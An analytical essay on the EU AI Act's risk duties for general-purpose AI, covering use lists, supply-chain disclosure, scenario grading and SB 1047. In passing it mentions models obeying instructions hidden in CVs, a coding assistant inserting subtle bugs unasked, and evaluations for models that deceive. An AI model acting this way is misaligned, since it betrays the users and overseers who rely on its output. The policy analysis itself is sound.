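In *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (June 2023), Hacker made the same argument against Parliament's text, which would have required developers to consider six broad interests in countless uses. He compared models to screws. Most screws only have to hold furniture together, and they need to meet the standard for spaceships only when someone uses them to build one. In his view, the full risk assessment should likewise wait until someone uses the model in a high-risk application.

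### A worked count

None of these papers estimates how much work this takes. The following figures are invented, but they show why the task can look hopeless and how much that depends on the method.

Suppose a developer has to consider 25 high-risk uses. For each use it examines 10 protected interests, such as privacy and equal treatment, and 5 groups of people who might suffer, such as disabled applicants. It also distinguishes 4 ways of integrating the model, from a plain chat window to an agent that acts by itself. If it treats every combination separately, it has a table with

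25 × 10 × 5 × 4 = 5,000 cells.

At 4 hours per cell, the assessment takes 20,000 hours, or roughly a year's work for twelve people. Each additional use adds 200 cells, or 800 hours. A fifth way of integrating the model would add 1,250 cells, or 5,000 hours, because the developer would have to assess every use again.

Few competent engineers would assess each use separately, because the same fault appears in many uses. A model that invents a degree for a job applicant may also invent an income for a loan applicant. If it follows instructions hidden in a CV, it will probably follow them in a student's essay. The developer can test for these shared causes once, using material from several fields, and then assess what risks each use adds.

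Suppose there are 12 shared causes, including bias, false output and leaks of personal data, and that testing each thoroughly takes 200 hours, or 2,400 hours in all. Spending another 40 hours on the risks specific to each of the 25 uses adds 1,000 hours. The total is 3,400 hours, about a sixth of the first estimate, and assessing a new use takes 40 hours instead of 800.

This approach saves time only if the causes really are shared. A model may treat men and women alike when it answers general questions but still mark down CVs with career gaps, which are more common among women. The developer has to sample enough fields to notice this, and 200 hours per cause may be too few, although automated testing might reduce the hours needed. The count is not a reliable estimate of the work a real assessment would take, but it does show that the work need not multiply with the number of uses.

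### How well the premises hold up

The claim about versatility is sound. A text-only model can be useful in most of the eight areas on the EU's list, although it cannot pick out a face in a crowd.

Hacker and colleagues are also mostly right about good faith. The developer of a popular chat model could not have credibly claimed to have no reason to expect high-risk uses, and under Article 4c such a claim would have had no effect. They allow one exception, where the developer can verifiably prevent the misuse by technical means. The Spanish compromise took a similar approach and gave refusing prompts as an example. Preventing misuse this way would often be hard in practice, since a manager screening job applicants can ask an assistant to "put these texts in order of relevance" without mentioning a job.

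The argument is weakest where it moves from covering every listed use to analysing every risk of each one. The Council's Article 9 covered only the foreseeable risks that were "most likely to occur" and that the provider could reasonably do something about. Hacker and colleagues quote the words about likelihood but then describe a duty to analyse every possible application for its effects on all possible fundamental rights. For the ranking of job applicants, the actual duty would have covered bias and hidden instructions, which a developer can test for and reduce. A developer can do little about a manager who never checks the results, beyond warning her in the instructions for use.

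Limiting the duty to the risks "most likely to occur" made it feasible but weakened the main reason for having it, because the phrase selects risks by probability and ignores severity. A developer could have complied by documenting a frequent nuisance while leaving out an improbable disaster.

The critics also gave too little weight to the Commission's power to adapt the rules. They mention it when describing Article 4b but then argue as if the ordinary high-risk duties would have applied unchanged. The Commission could have asked for tests of shared causes instead of a separate analysis for each use, but nobody could know whether it would. The German industry association Bitkom (2022) objected that legislators should not leave such a central question to an administrative body, and a company trying to plan ahead would have had reason to agree. Hacker and colleagues show that the unadapted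 duties would have been a bad fit, but not that the Council's actual proposal was unworkable. Its defenders could not have shown that it would work either.

Many risks depend on the deployment. The developer of the chat model doesn't know what job the applicants want or how many of them have taken parental leave, but it can still test whether the model ranks the same CV lower under a foreign name. The Council's text allowed for some division of labour, since Article 4b also required providers of general-purpose systems to cooperate with companies that built high-risk systems on them and to give those companies the necessary information.

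The comparison with screws has limited use because a spaceship builder can test when a screw breaks, while a company building a recruitment tool cannot inspect a model's training data unless the developer lets it. Hacker and colleagues concede that companies further down the supply chain may lack the data and expertise that many of the high-risk duties require, and they propose dividing the work.

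The effort wasted on uses that never happen depends on the method. If 10 of the 25 uses in the count come to nothing, a developer who filled in every cell has wasted 8,000 of its 20,000 hours. A developer who tested shared causes has wasted only 400 of 3,400, because the tests for bias and false output still serve the other 15 uses. The developer may not know before release which 10 to leave out.

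### Would the duty have favoured large companies?

Hacker and colleagues warned that small companies and open-source developers could not afford to comply, which would leave the market to companies such as Google, Meta, and Microsoft with its partner OpenAI. Hacker later wrote of a possible "Google/Microsoft duopoly". This is plausible because an assessment costs about the same whether its developer has a thousand customers or a hundred million. The twelve people in the invented count would be more than half the staff of a company of twenty, but 0.6 percent of a company of two thousand. Hacker and colleagues added that earlier research had found similar effects from the EU's data protection law.

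But their claim that "all entities", large or small, would face the same duties is wrong about the Council's text. Article 55a exempted micro, small and medium-sized companies from Article 4b, provided they had no partner or linked enterprises. A start-up in which a large technology company held a big stake could therefore have lost the exemption. An independent small developer would have kept it however capable its model was, which someone worried about safety might object to.

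The competition claim is stronger against Parliament's Article 28b, which applied to developers of any size and covered models under open-source licences. The cost of complying would still have depended on what regulators accepted as a reasonable search.

Microsoft lobbied against both versions, which is weak evidence against the theory that they would have let it dominate the market. A company may oppose a rule that costs it money even if the rule hurts its competitors more, and Microsoft also asked for lighter duties on foundation models that nobody had commercially deployed.

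### The return of the problem in 2026

The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 would treat an assistant sold for any task, without consistent limits, as intended for high-risk uses. According to Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026), the intended purpose generally remains the key criterion, whereas the Council had replaced it with possible use. For an assistant with no stated limits, however, the two tests give much the same result, and the provider has to assess many uses it may never have thought about.

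| | Council's text, December 2022 | Draft guidelines, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What makes the high-risk duties apply | The system may serve a high-risk use | The provider presents the system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses |
| How the provider can avoid them | By excluding all high-risk uses in good faith, with no sufficient reason to expect misuse | By excluding high-risk uses clearly and consistently in all its materials |
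| Adaptation of the duties to general-purpose systems | The Commission must adapt them before they apply | None |
| Independent small companies | Exempt | Not exempt |

Providers can therefore avoid the duties much more easily than they could have under the Council's text. A provider that knows managers use its assistant to rank CVs can still rely on a written exclusion. Under Article 4c, that knowledge would have invalidated the exclusion. The Spanish compromise would also have required technical measures.

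A provider that sets no limits on its system's intended purpose is in some ways worse off than it would have been in 2022. The ordinary high-risk duties apply to it without adaptation. Article 9, as adopted in 2024, still excludes risks that the provider cannot reasonably reduce, but it now covers all "reasonably foreseeable" risks of the intended purpose, rather than only the most likely ones. A provider whose system is intended for every purpose therefore has a great many risks to assess. The Commission can issue guidelines on how such a provider should do the assessment, and it could recommend testing shared causes once, but guidelines cannot release anyone from a duty in the Act.

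The objection that Hacker and colleagues raised therefore applies again, though only to companies that insist on selling an assistant for every purpose.

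## What lists of uses miss, and who should assess what

If a company consistently excludes the listed uses, the EU's high-risk duties don't apply to its assistant, whatever else people do with it. Critics of use lists say this leaves out too much, for three reasons that are easy to confuse. A product can do harm without anyone using it in a sensitive field. A model can acquire a fault during training that the company deploying it cannot repair. And a harm can be so small in each use, and spread across so many uses, that examining any listed use would not reveal it.

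### Dangerous abilities in ordinary products

The EU's list of sensitive uses does not include writing software. But a programming assistant that is good at finding flaws in code for programmers to fix is also good at finding flaws for an attacker who wants to break into, say, a hospital's network.

Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, argue that a model with sufficiently dangerous capabilities can pose risks even in fields that look harmless. They want regulators to assess the model as well as the field of use, and propose two kinds of test. One measures whether the model can do dangerous things, such as exploit software flaws, deceive people or help to build weapons. The other measures whether it tends to use such abilities harmfully of its own accord. Their rule of thumb is to treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities are enough to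 cause extreme harm, assuming that somebody misuses it or that it misbehaves. Extreme harm here means roughly tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An attack on one hospital would fall well short of that, but the same ability might work against hundreds of hospitals.

The best objection is that breaking into a hospital's network is already a crime, and the law does not normally make crowbar manufacturers study burglary. This is a fair point about blame but a weaker one about prevention. The police may never identify the attacker. The developer can test the model before release, train it to refuse certain requests and, unless it has published the model for anyone to download, cut off suspicious users. A crowbar manufacturer can do none of this. Criminal law also requires a culprit, and there may not be one if a programming assistant inserts subtle bugs into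 code without being asked to, a possibility that Shevlane and colleagues consider.

The claim is therefore strong, but it covers only a few severe harms. It does not cover a model misreading a job applicant's CV, because Shevlane and colleagues leave out the risk that a model performs an important task badly.

### Faults that come from training

In April 2023, Gebru, Hanna and colleagues urged EU legislators to regulate the development of general-purpose AI as well as its use (*Five considerations to guide the regulation of “General Purpose AI”*). The AI Now Institute, a policy research group whose staff helped lead the work, reported more than 50 other signatories.

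The brief points out that companies can adapt the same model to screen CVs or to write poetry. The model may have the same faults in both uses, although poetry seems much safer. It may repeat prejudices from its training text, or reproduce phone numbers and medical documents it has memorised. Gebru and colleagues write that such harms will occur however companies adapt the model, and that "they can only be addressed in the GPAI model itself".

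Companies that build on a general-purpose model can reduce some of its risks themselves. A company building a recruitment tool, for example, can remove names from CVs before the model reads them and block outputs that look like phone numbers. But any phone numbers the model has memorised remain in it, and a model that has learned to prefer men may still mark down candidates who attended a women's college or have a career gap. Pouget and Zuhdi (2024), in *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act*, consider it uncertain how far companies that adopt a model can reduce bias by training it further. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) shows, mathematically and in experiments, that when the original model satisfies certain definitions of fairness, the companies building on it face different trade-offs between fairness and performance, even if they define fairness differently. These results show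 that the developer's choices affect those companies, but not that the companies are unable to reduce bias themselves.

*Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation* (2023) takes nearly the opposite view. It argues that harm often arises when people interact with AI rather than while the AI is learning, so for most purposes legislators should concentrate on specific tasks until they have more evidence. The personnel manager who accepts a ranking without checking it is a good example. But the model can be at fault too, and an applicant may lose the job only because both the manager and the model made mistakes.

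A better objection is that even if the software house cannot fix faults from training, the developer could tell it what the model was trained on and where it does badly. A contract could also oblige the developer to answer questions. The software house would then assess the hiring risks itself. If this worked, the claim about training faults would be an argument for disclosure, and the developer would not have to assess hiring. Gebru and colleagues doubt that it would work. They argue that companies that build on a model usually cannot examine its training data, and that a disclaimer buried in the documentation would, like privacy notices, do little to protect people.

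### Small harms in very many uses

Suppose a woman asks a chat assistant whether she can still claim a housing benefit, and it wrongly tells her she has missed the deadline. She loses a few hundred euros and may never find out why. The EU's list covers systems that help public authorities decide on benefits, but not an assistant that advises claimants.

In a hypothetical case where two million people a year ask such questions and one answer in 200 wrongly discourages someone from claiming, 10,000 people a year give up money they were entitled to. A public authority's own claims software would be on the list, and it would cause a scandal if it wrongly rejected that many claims.

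Gebru and colleagues come close to this argument when they ask regulators to consider effects on whole populations. But their example is a facial recognition tool that misidentifies suspects from a racial minority because of how its developers collected the training images. That harm occurs in policing, which the list covers, so the example supports the claim about training faults better than it supports this argument. Testing the model for dangerous capabilities would not help much either. Shevlane and colleagues set aside what they call structural risks, which depend especially heavily on how a system interacts with society, because model tests reveal less about them.

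Other laws already cover many ordinary uses. Hacker (2023), in *Expert Testimony on Generative AI*, a statement for a German parliamentary committee, notes that data protection, discrimination and product liability law apply to developers. Sector rules can also work without special provisions for AI. Pouget and Zuhdi report that 240 AI-based medical devices, over half of them for radiology, received the mark of conformity with European rules between 2015 and March 2020, although no standards covered AI in such devices. Most of the devices had narrow applications and well-defined data, so regulators could judge them. Pouget and Zuhdi expect the sector rules to fit general-purpose models less well.

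Sector law works well where there is a sector regulator and someone who complains. The woman who asked about her benefit has no reason to complain, since she believes the answer. Only someone who sees many conversations could notice the pattern. Hacker would leave broad analysis of this kind to the EU's AI Office, national regulators or specialised nonprofits. They would need data on how people use the models, which *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) lists among the things companies disclose least. The claim about small harms is plausible but hard to test without such data. If it is right, monitoring after release would do more good than a longer list of uses.

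### Hacker's three layers

Legislators can divide the assessment between the developer and the companies that use its model. Hacker proposes to do this in three layers.

Minimum standards would apply to every foundation model and include existing law, transparency, cybersecurity, limits on harmful content and some attention to the climate. Developers would also check whether their training data represent different groups fairly. Hacker thinks discrimination is too important to leave to the companies that later use the model, and wants developers to prevent it "even on birthday cards". To balance the data, a developer might copy texts about nurses and doctors and swap the sexes in the copies. The effort required would depend on the size of the company.

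Formal risk management would begin only when someone uses the model for a high-risk purpose, just as screws have to meet spacecraft standards only when they are used in a spacecraft. For example, the risks of ranking job applicants would be assessed once someone built a recruitment tool with the model.

The remaining layer would require developers that have authorised a use to cooperate with the companies responsible for it, under confidentiality agreements and, if necessary, court orders that protect trade secrets. A person harmed could claim full damages from either the developer or the deployer, and the two would settle their shares between themselves. A company would not be liable for anything beyond its influence over the model.

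This division is sensible for hiring, and it avoids assessing hundreds of hypothetical uses in advance. But while a screw manufacturer can make different screws for furniture and spacecraft, an AI developer often sells the same model to poets and recruiters. Either that model is good enough for recruitment or the software company has to make up for its shortcomings. Hacker accepts this for discrimination, so he addresses discrimination in the minimum standards.

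The proposal is weaker on dangerous abilities because it does not require developers to assess them before release. Hacker relies mainly on registered volunteers and organisations that would try to provoke harmful output and report the results. His June 2023 article proposed that developers deal with these reports within two or three days. That might be quick enough for hate speech, but someone attacking a hospital may need only one useful answer. The adopted AI Act addresses this through a separate duty covering the systemic risks of the most advanced models.

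### What developers must tell other companies

Article 53 contains the Act's main rules on passing information down the chain. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, the developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, including the results of its evaluations, and give it to the authorities on request. The developer must also give system providers enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do and to meet their own duties under the Act, subject to the protection of trade secrets. It must publish a summary of the training content. Developers of open-source models are exempt from the duties to keep technical documentation and inform system providers, unless the model poses systemic risk.

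*Annex XII* sets the minimum information that a model's developer must give system providers. This includes the model's intended tasks, its acceptable-use policy, its architecture and size, the formats it accepts, and the type and origin of its training data. It does not include error rates or bias test results.

The EU Code of Practice contains a *Model Documentation Form* that lists who should receive each item. Some items matter a good deal for recruitment.

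| Information | Authorities, on request | System providers |
|---|---|---|
| Intended or prohibited uses | Yes | Yes |
| Type and origin of the training data, and how the developer cleaned them | Yes | Yes |
| Languages, regions and subjects that the data cover | Yes | No |
| Measures to detect bias in the data | Yes | No |
| Reasons for the main decisions in training | Yes | No |
| Hardware and software needed to run the model | No | Yes |

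Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, describe the information for system providers as a strict subset of the documentation for authorities. This is right except for practical items such as the required hardware. An authority checking the recruitment tool can ask, through the AI Office, how the developer looked for bias in its data. Oddly, the form does not entitle the software house to the same answer, even though the software house has to prove that the tool complies.

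The software house can still ask the developer for more information. Under the transparency chapter published by the European Commission, developers that sign the Code promise to provide further information that a system provider needs to understand the model or comply with the Act, normally within 14 days. Punzi and colleagues conclude that the Code fails to close the information gaps, which seems slightly harsh given this promise. But trade secrets limit the promise, and the software house has to know what to ask for.

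### One hiring tool along the chain

Punzi and colleagues worked with staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo on a design for a recruitment tool that uses another company's model. The tool extracts information from CVs and job descriptions, converts it into a form it can compare, scores the applicants and draws up a shortlist for a person to choose from. To help providers of such tools comply with the Act, the team broke the Act's requirements down into 94 checks and 488 questions. Many of the questions are hard to answer without help from the model's developer.

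In the case of the software house and the supermarket chain, the important facts are spread out roughly as follows.

| | Developer | Software house | Supermarket chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Knows most about them | Knows their type and origin, and how the developer cleaned them | Knows what the software house passes on |
| Error rates by group | Can test the model on sample CVs, but not the finished tool | Can test the finished tool on sample CVs | Sees real scores, but may not know which group an applicant belongs to |
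| Applicant pool | Does not know it | Knows it only if the chain shares it | Knows it |
| Employer's decision rule | Does not know it | Knows it only if the chain explains it | Knows it |

A small calculation shows why this matters. Suppose the tool sometimes misreads foreign degrees. The number of applicants who wrongly miss the shortlist is

W = n × r × c

where n is the number of applicants with foreign degrees, r is the share of those degrees that the tool misreads, and c is the share of the misread applicants who would otherwise have made the shortlist. With 60 such applicants, a misreading rate of 10 percent and c at one half, W is 3. If a recruiter reads every application whatever its score, c may fall to zero. If a larger recruitment round attracts 400 such applicants, W rises to 20.

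The chain knows n, and the software house can estimate r. They have to combine what they know to work out c, because c depends on how many points are lost when a degree is misread and on where the chain sets the cutoff. The developer knows none of the three numbers, but it may be the only company that can explain why r is so high.

Some facts are missing even if everyone cooperates. The chain never employs the people it rejects, so nobody finds out how well they would have done the job. An "error" by the tool usually means that its output differed from a recruiter's judgment or some other imperfect measure. If the chain does not record ethnicity, nobody can calculate actual rejection rates by ethnic group. If the developer updates the model, the software house's test results may no longer hold, and the chain may not know about the update.

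The cause of a problem is also hard to trace when several companies are involved. Low scores for foreign degrees might come from gaps in the training data, the software house's instructions to the model or the chain's job description. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) notes that it is often unclear whether discrimination stems from the model, later changes or misuse. It proposes that developers disclose which companies use their models and in which fields, so that researchers and regulators can trace a fault to its source. At present a developer may not have to tell anyone that its model is being used to rank job applicants.

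The software house can still test for faults by submitting the same CV under two names, or removing one line at a time, and comparing the scores. Punzi and colleagues include such tests among the evidence a provider can collect even when the model is closed. Without seeing the training data, the software house can therefore detect a fault more easily than it can explain or repair one, although it will find only the faults it thinks to test for. An open model lets it examine more of the model's internals, but the developer may owe it no documentation.

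The applicant is at the far end of the supply chain. The Act gives people a right to have the deployer explain a decision based on a high-risk system, but *AI Supply Chains* shows that explanations become less accurate as a supply chain gets longer and wider. The supermarket would have to explain a rejection using the software house's account of a model that neither company built.

### Do system providers get what they need?

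Research from 2025 and 2026 mostly suggests they do not, but much of the evidence is indirect. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes AI supply chains in which companies often disclose little about whom they depend on. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds that the Act reduces some imbalances of power along the chain but leaves significant ones, because system providers still rely on developers' assurances about how a model behaves.

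The best figures come from Wan and colleagues, who scored 13 developers on 100 indicators of transparency. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. Part of the fall may reflect new indicators and newly included companies, but some developers also stopped publishing information they used to disclose. Training data was among the areas where developers disclosed the least. Signatories of the Code scored slightly higher than other companies, mostly because they disclosed more about matters such as usage policies.

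These scores measure what developers tell the public, and paying customers may learn more in private. The differences between companies give this some support, since the three highest scorers, led by IBM with 95 points, all sell mainly to businesses, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Business customers may get information because they ask for it, but the index cannot show whether they get enough to assess a recruitment tool.

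The software house may find it easier to comply with the Act than its lack of information suggests. *Governance-as-Code* (2026) argues that companies further down the chain can largely rely on the developer's documentation and pass it on, and that the Act does not require them to document every item in a training set drawn from the web. This spares the software house an impossible task, but it does not help an applicant who was rejected because of a fault the documentation leaves out.

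Nobody has yet had to test whether the documents are good enough. The duty to provide them has applied since August 2025, as *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) points out, but the high-risk duties that depend on them will not start until December 2027 at the earliest. In the meantime, the companies are supposed to settle the details in written agreements. The AI Office may recommend voluntary model terms for these agreements, but according to Punzi and colleagues it had not published any by November 2026. A small software company therefore has to negotiate with a much larger developer without official terms to refer to.

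Pouget and Zuhdi suggest borrowing from the standard for medical-device software. Under that standard, a manufacturer that builds someone else's software into a device must assess it, and if the documentation is inadequate, the manufacturer must add its own controls, risk analysis and tests. Under a similar rule for AI, a secretive developer's model would be expensive to use, so the software house would have a reason to choose a developer that answers its questions, provided that more than one company offers a good enough model.

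## Grading each risk scenario instead of each field of use

The same recruitment tool may treat many applicants unfairly at one employer and hardly any at another, but the EU's list barely accounts for the difference.

In *AI Risk Assessment*, Novelli, Casolari and colleagues (2024) argue that knowing a system's field of use is not enough to judge how large a risk is, so the AI Act's duties will be too strict for some systems and too lenient for others. Writing before the Act was final, they proposed keeping its four categories (unacceptable, high, limited and minimal risk) but assigning them to risk scenarios. The same system could then be high-risk in one setting and minimal-risk in another.

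Both errors are easy to find. A program that only detects duplicate job applications is in a listed area, so its provider may have to document why it qualifies for the exception for minor tasks. A program that summarises patients' records for hospital doctors is not in Annex III, although a bad summary could kill someone. The program is high-risk only if it counts as a medical device that an outside body must check.

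Some legal scholars add that legislators had little evidence for the areas they chose, and that the Act hardly weighs a system's benefits against its risks. Under EU medical device law, which does weigh them, a manufacturer can argue that an opaque diagnostic system is accurate enough to justify its opacity, but it is unclear whether the AI Act allows the same argument.

### Four determinants of risk

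The method comes from climate science. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate research, has often traced a risk to three determinants: hazard, exposure and vulnerability. In a heatwave, the heat is the hazard, people working outdoors are exposed to it, and poor health makes some of them more vulnerable. In *A framework for complex climate change risk assessment*, Simpson, Mach and colleagues (2021) added a fourth determinant, response, which is what people do about climate change. They also split each determinant into drivers, such as income and age for vulnerability.

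Novelli and colleagues apply this to AI. Their main example is software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. The table compares some of the software's risk drivers with those of an invented hospital tool.

| Determinant | Predicting reoffending | Summarising patients' records |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard: the source of harm | Opaque model; outdated or incomplete data | The model leaves out details |
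| Exposure: the people and values it can reach | Defendants; equality; the right to a defence | Patients with drug allergies |
| Vulnerability: what makes them easier to harm | Poverty; ethnicity; judges who don't understand the software | Patients too ill to correct the doctor |
| Response: existing measures | Rules against using postcodes | A pharmacist who checks the original record |

Risk drivers can add up, or they can compound, which means that together they have an effect they would not have separately. In 2018, wind, drought and heat combined to cause wildfires that killed about a hundred people in the Greek region of Attica. Unrepresentative data and an opaque model can compound too, because nobody can see that the data are skewing the results. Drivers can also cascade, with one setting off the next.

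A response to a risk can create new risks. During Cape Town's drought of 2015 to 2018, richer households installed private water supplies, which threatened the city's income from selling water. Doctors who know that a pharmacist checks their prescriptions may read the records less carefully.

The assessor also considers risks from outside the system. If a skin-cancer program misdiagnoses patients and outdated liability law leaves it unclear who must pay, the two problems together harm patients more than either would alone. Regulation can also create risks, for example when a ban deprives patients of a useful tool.

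### From determinants to a grade

For each scenario, the assessor estimates how likely the harm is, which depends on hazard and response, and how severe it would be, which depends on hazard, exposure and vulnerability. Novelli and colleagues then use a matrix to turn these two estimates into a risk category.

| Severity | 0–20% likely | 20–40% | 40–60% | 60–80% | 80–100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
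| Major | Limited | High | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
| Serious | Minimal | High | High | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
| Moderate | Minimal | Limited | High | High | High |
| Light | Minimal | Minimal | Limited | High | High |
| Negligible | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Limited | Limited |

They give no rule for turning drivers into percentages, and they accept that other people might fill in some cells differently. A bigger problem is that the first column of the matrix covers too wide a range of probabilities. A 15 percent chance of the worst kind of harm counts as limited risk, which under the Act means little more than transparency duties. The American aviation limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours would fall in the same column. For severe harms, the matrix needs much finer divisions between low probabilities.

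### A hospital and a shop

Suppose a hospital uses a language model to summarise records, and a shop uses the same model to answer customers' questions. All the figures that follow are invented. In both places, the model leaves an important detail out of one text in 1,000.

In the hospital, the missing detail is a drug allergy. Each year the model summarises the records of 2,000 patients with a serious allergy, so it omits about two allergies. If one omission in four leads a doctor to give the patient the drug, the chance of at least one such accident in a year is

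1 − (1 − 0.001 × 0.25)²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 39%.

The harm is major, so the scenario is high-risk. The hospital then has a pharmacist check every prescription against the original record, and she catches nine out of ten mistakes. This lowers the chance of an accident to 5 percent and the scenario's grade to limited risk.

In the shop, the missing detail is the deadline for returning goods. With 20,000 questions a year about returns, a customer will almost certainly lose a refund, but the harm is negligible. Then the shop opens a bakery counter, and customers ask the assistant which cakes contain nuts. If 2,000 of these questions come from people with a serious allergy, and one omission in four leads to a severe reaction, the risk is the same as in the hospital without the pharmacist.

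| Scenario | Severity | Chance of at least one case a year | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital, no check | Major | 39% | High |
| Hospital, pharmacist checks | Major | 5% | Limited |
| Shop, returns | Negligible | 99% | Limited |
| Shop, nut allergies | Major | 39% | High |

The example of a bakery's AI assistant supports grading each scenario. A list of uses would miss the danger because Annex III doesn't cover selling cakes. Considering the scenario reveals the danger and suggests a remedy, such as having the assistant refer all allergy questions to the staff.

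But suppose the hospital merges with another and has 4,000 patients with serious allergies. Without the pharmacist, the chance of at least one accident a year rises to 63 percent. The scenario's grade becomes "unacceptable", which means a ban under the Act, although each patient is as safe as before. For a single patient, the chance is 0.025 percent and the grade would be "limited". Novelli and colleagues do not specify whether likelihood refers to a patient, a hospital or a year, so an assessor could change the grade by changing the unit.

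### The proportionality test

The grade from the matrix is provisional until the assessor checks whether the duties that come with it do more harm than good. British safety law has a similar principle, "as low as reasonably practicable", under which a company must keep reducing a risk until the cost of going further is grossly disproportionate to the gain. Novelli and colleagues measure gross disproportion with a test that the legal theorist Robert Alexy developed for conflicts between constitutional principles.

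Under this test, the category must help to protect some value, and no milder category may protect it equally well. The protection must also be worth the damage to other values. Novelli and colleagues express this last requirement as a formula:

Wxy = (Ix × Wx) / (Cy × Wy)

Here x is a value that the system serves, such as public safety, and y is a value that it endangers, such as privacy. Ix measures how much the category's duties interfere with x: 16 for unacceptable risk, 4 for high, 2 for limited and 1 for minimal. Cy measures how important it is to protect y in this scenario, on a scale of 1 (light), 2, 4 and 16 (major). Wx and Wy measure the general importance of x and y. The authors suggest that a result between 1 and 4 is proportionate. Above 4 the category is too strict, and below 1 it is too lenient.

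For the reoffending software, they start from "unacceptable", its category in a draft of the Act. They set Ix at 16 and the other three numbers at 4, which gives 64 / 16 = 4, just inside the range, so the ban passes. If the category is "high" instead, Ix falls to 4 and the result is 16 / 16 = 1, which also passes. With the other three numbers unchanged, the test therefore justifies both banning the software and allowing it with safeguards.

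The formula can be useful for ruling out a category that is clearly wrong, but it often does not show which of the others is right. For example, if the two values have equal general importance and the need to protect y is light, three of the four categories pass. The fixed values of Ix are also doubtful, because they imply that high-risk duties hamper a bakery as much as a hospital.

### Who chooses the scenarios

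The most ambitious version of the proposal would have the Commission set the main drivers and the general weights of the values, and national authorities build the scenarios. Novelli and colleagues consider this version the least practicable because it would change how the Act works. They think companies could more realistically use the method themselves, either to show that a listed system poses no significant risk or to manage the risks of a high-risk system. The adopted Act gives both tasks to the provider.

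A provider could then choose to grade only mild scenarios. The supplier of the hospital's tool might grade a scenario in which the summary misspells a patient's name, but not one in which it omits an allergy. An official list of risk drivers would not prevent this, because a driver such as incomplete summaries can appear in both harmless and deadly scenarios.

The method also lacks a rule for combining the grades of several scenarios. If only the worst scenario counts, almost every general-purpose assistant is high-risk, because somebody can always think of a terrible use. If the provider takes an average, a hundred harmless scenarios can hide a dangerous one, such as the allergy scenario. The best rule is probably to grade each deployment by its worst realistic scenario and let the authorities add scenarios that the provider has left out.

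Between summer 2024 and early 2025, the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) interviewed providers and deployers in fields such as employment, policing and asylum. FRA's *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that none of them assessed risks to fundamental rights in a structured way. Interviewees sometimes disagreed about whether the same system was high-risk. They may do better later, since the Act was new and many were waiting for guidance, but a method with dozens of drivers would require more judgments on which they could disagree.

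But FRA also shows why scenarios are useful. Software can analyse asylum seekers' speech to help officials establish where they come from. If it is wrong and the officials don't notice, someone may lose the right to asylum. Even a short risk scenario makes this danger obvious, while calling the software's task "preparatory" conceals it.

Novelli and colleagues argue that scenarios "seem the only way" to avoid treating every general-purpose AI system alike. Scenarios work for the hospital's tool and the shop's assistant, but not for the model behind them. Nobody can fully foresee that model's uses, so its risk can't be graded until it is deployed for a particular one.

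### Scores for rights and scores for safety

Grozdanovski and De Cooman, in *Forget the Facts, Aim for the Rights*, point out that the Act, unlike EU rules on health and the environment, deals largely with threats to rights that are difficult to quantify. It is much harder to put a number on unequal treatment or a loss of privacy than on allergic reactions, which a hospital can count.

Novelli and colleagues agree that nobody can assign binding numbers to rights, and that attempts to rank the EU's fundamental rights have failed. They say they use numbers for clarity and that assessors can compare options without them, for instance by looking for an option that is better for at least one value and worse for none. But stricter duties usually protect one value at the expense of another, so such an option will rarely exist.

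Some legal scholars object to any scale, arguing that an action either violates a right or does not. This argument is convincing for clear violations. Teichmann writes in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* (2026) that if a system still discriminates systematically after its provider has taken precautions, the remaining risk would probably be unacceptable. A high score for efficiency should not change that. The objection is weaker for privacy, because the EU's Court of Justice balances privacy against other interests.

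Teichmann notes that the Act sets no numerical limits for harms to rights and expects providers to explain why the remaining risk is acceptable. A score cannot replace that explanation, especially since there are many measures of fairness and a provider can choose one on which its system does well.

### The cost in legal certainty

With a list of uses, a company can often find out its duties before it builds a product. If regulators grade scenarios instead, those duties may change when a hospital pharmacist leaves or a shop starts selling cakes. Teichmann also expects the acceptable level of risk to fall as better safeguards become standard, so the duties may change even if nothing changes at the hospital or the shop.

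Novelli and colleagues concede that their method could deter companies from using AI in the short run, and that grading broad fields makes approval and monitoring easier. They suggest that the EU specify the main drivers of risk for each field, that companies automate part of the work, and that a few deployers try the method first, perhaps with less risky systems. They expect more accurate grades to save more than the assessments cost in the long run, but they estimate neither amount. They answer the objection that national authorities would grade the same system differently by arguing that risks do differ between places and that the Commission and the Court of Justice would supervise the results. But court cases take years, and a small supplier may not be able to wait.

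The easiest way to limit the uncertainty is to use the list to determine which companies have duties, and scenarios only to determine what those companies must do. Article 9 of the Act allows this, and Novelli and colleagues consider it one of the two most practical uses of scenarios. The hospital would benefit if its tool counted as a high-risk medical device, but the bakery's customers would not, because nobody has to assess the shop's assistant under the list.

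## Laws that list severe harms

A bakery's chat assistant may run on the same model as software that virologists use. If the model is capable enough and nobody has restricted it, someone who wants help with a biological weapon could get it from either. Knowing where a system is deployed does little to prevent such harms, so some legislators have written laws that list severe harms regardless of where the system is deployed. These laws usually apply only to developers of the largest models.

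### SB 1047 and the veto

California's legislature passed a bill of this type, Senate Bill (SB) 1047, in August 2024. Gluck reported in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (2024) that the bill aimed to stop people from using models above a certain computing threshold to cause "critical harms", such as cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported that the bill would have required developers to send their safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held the developers liable for harm. Developers would also have needed a way to turn off the models they controlled.

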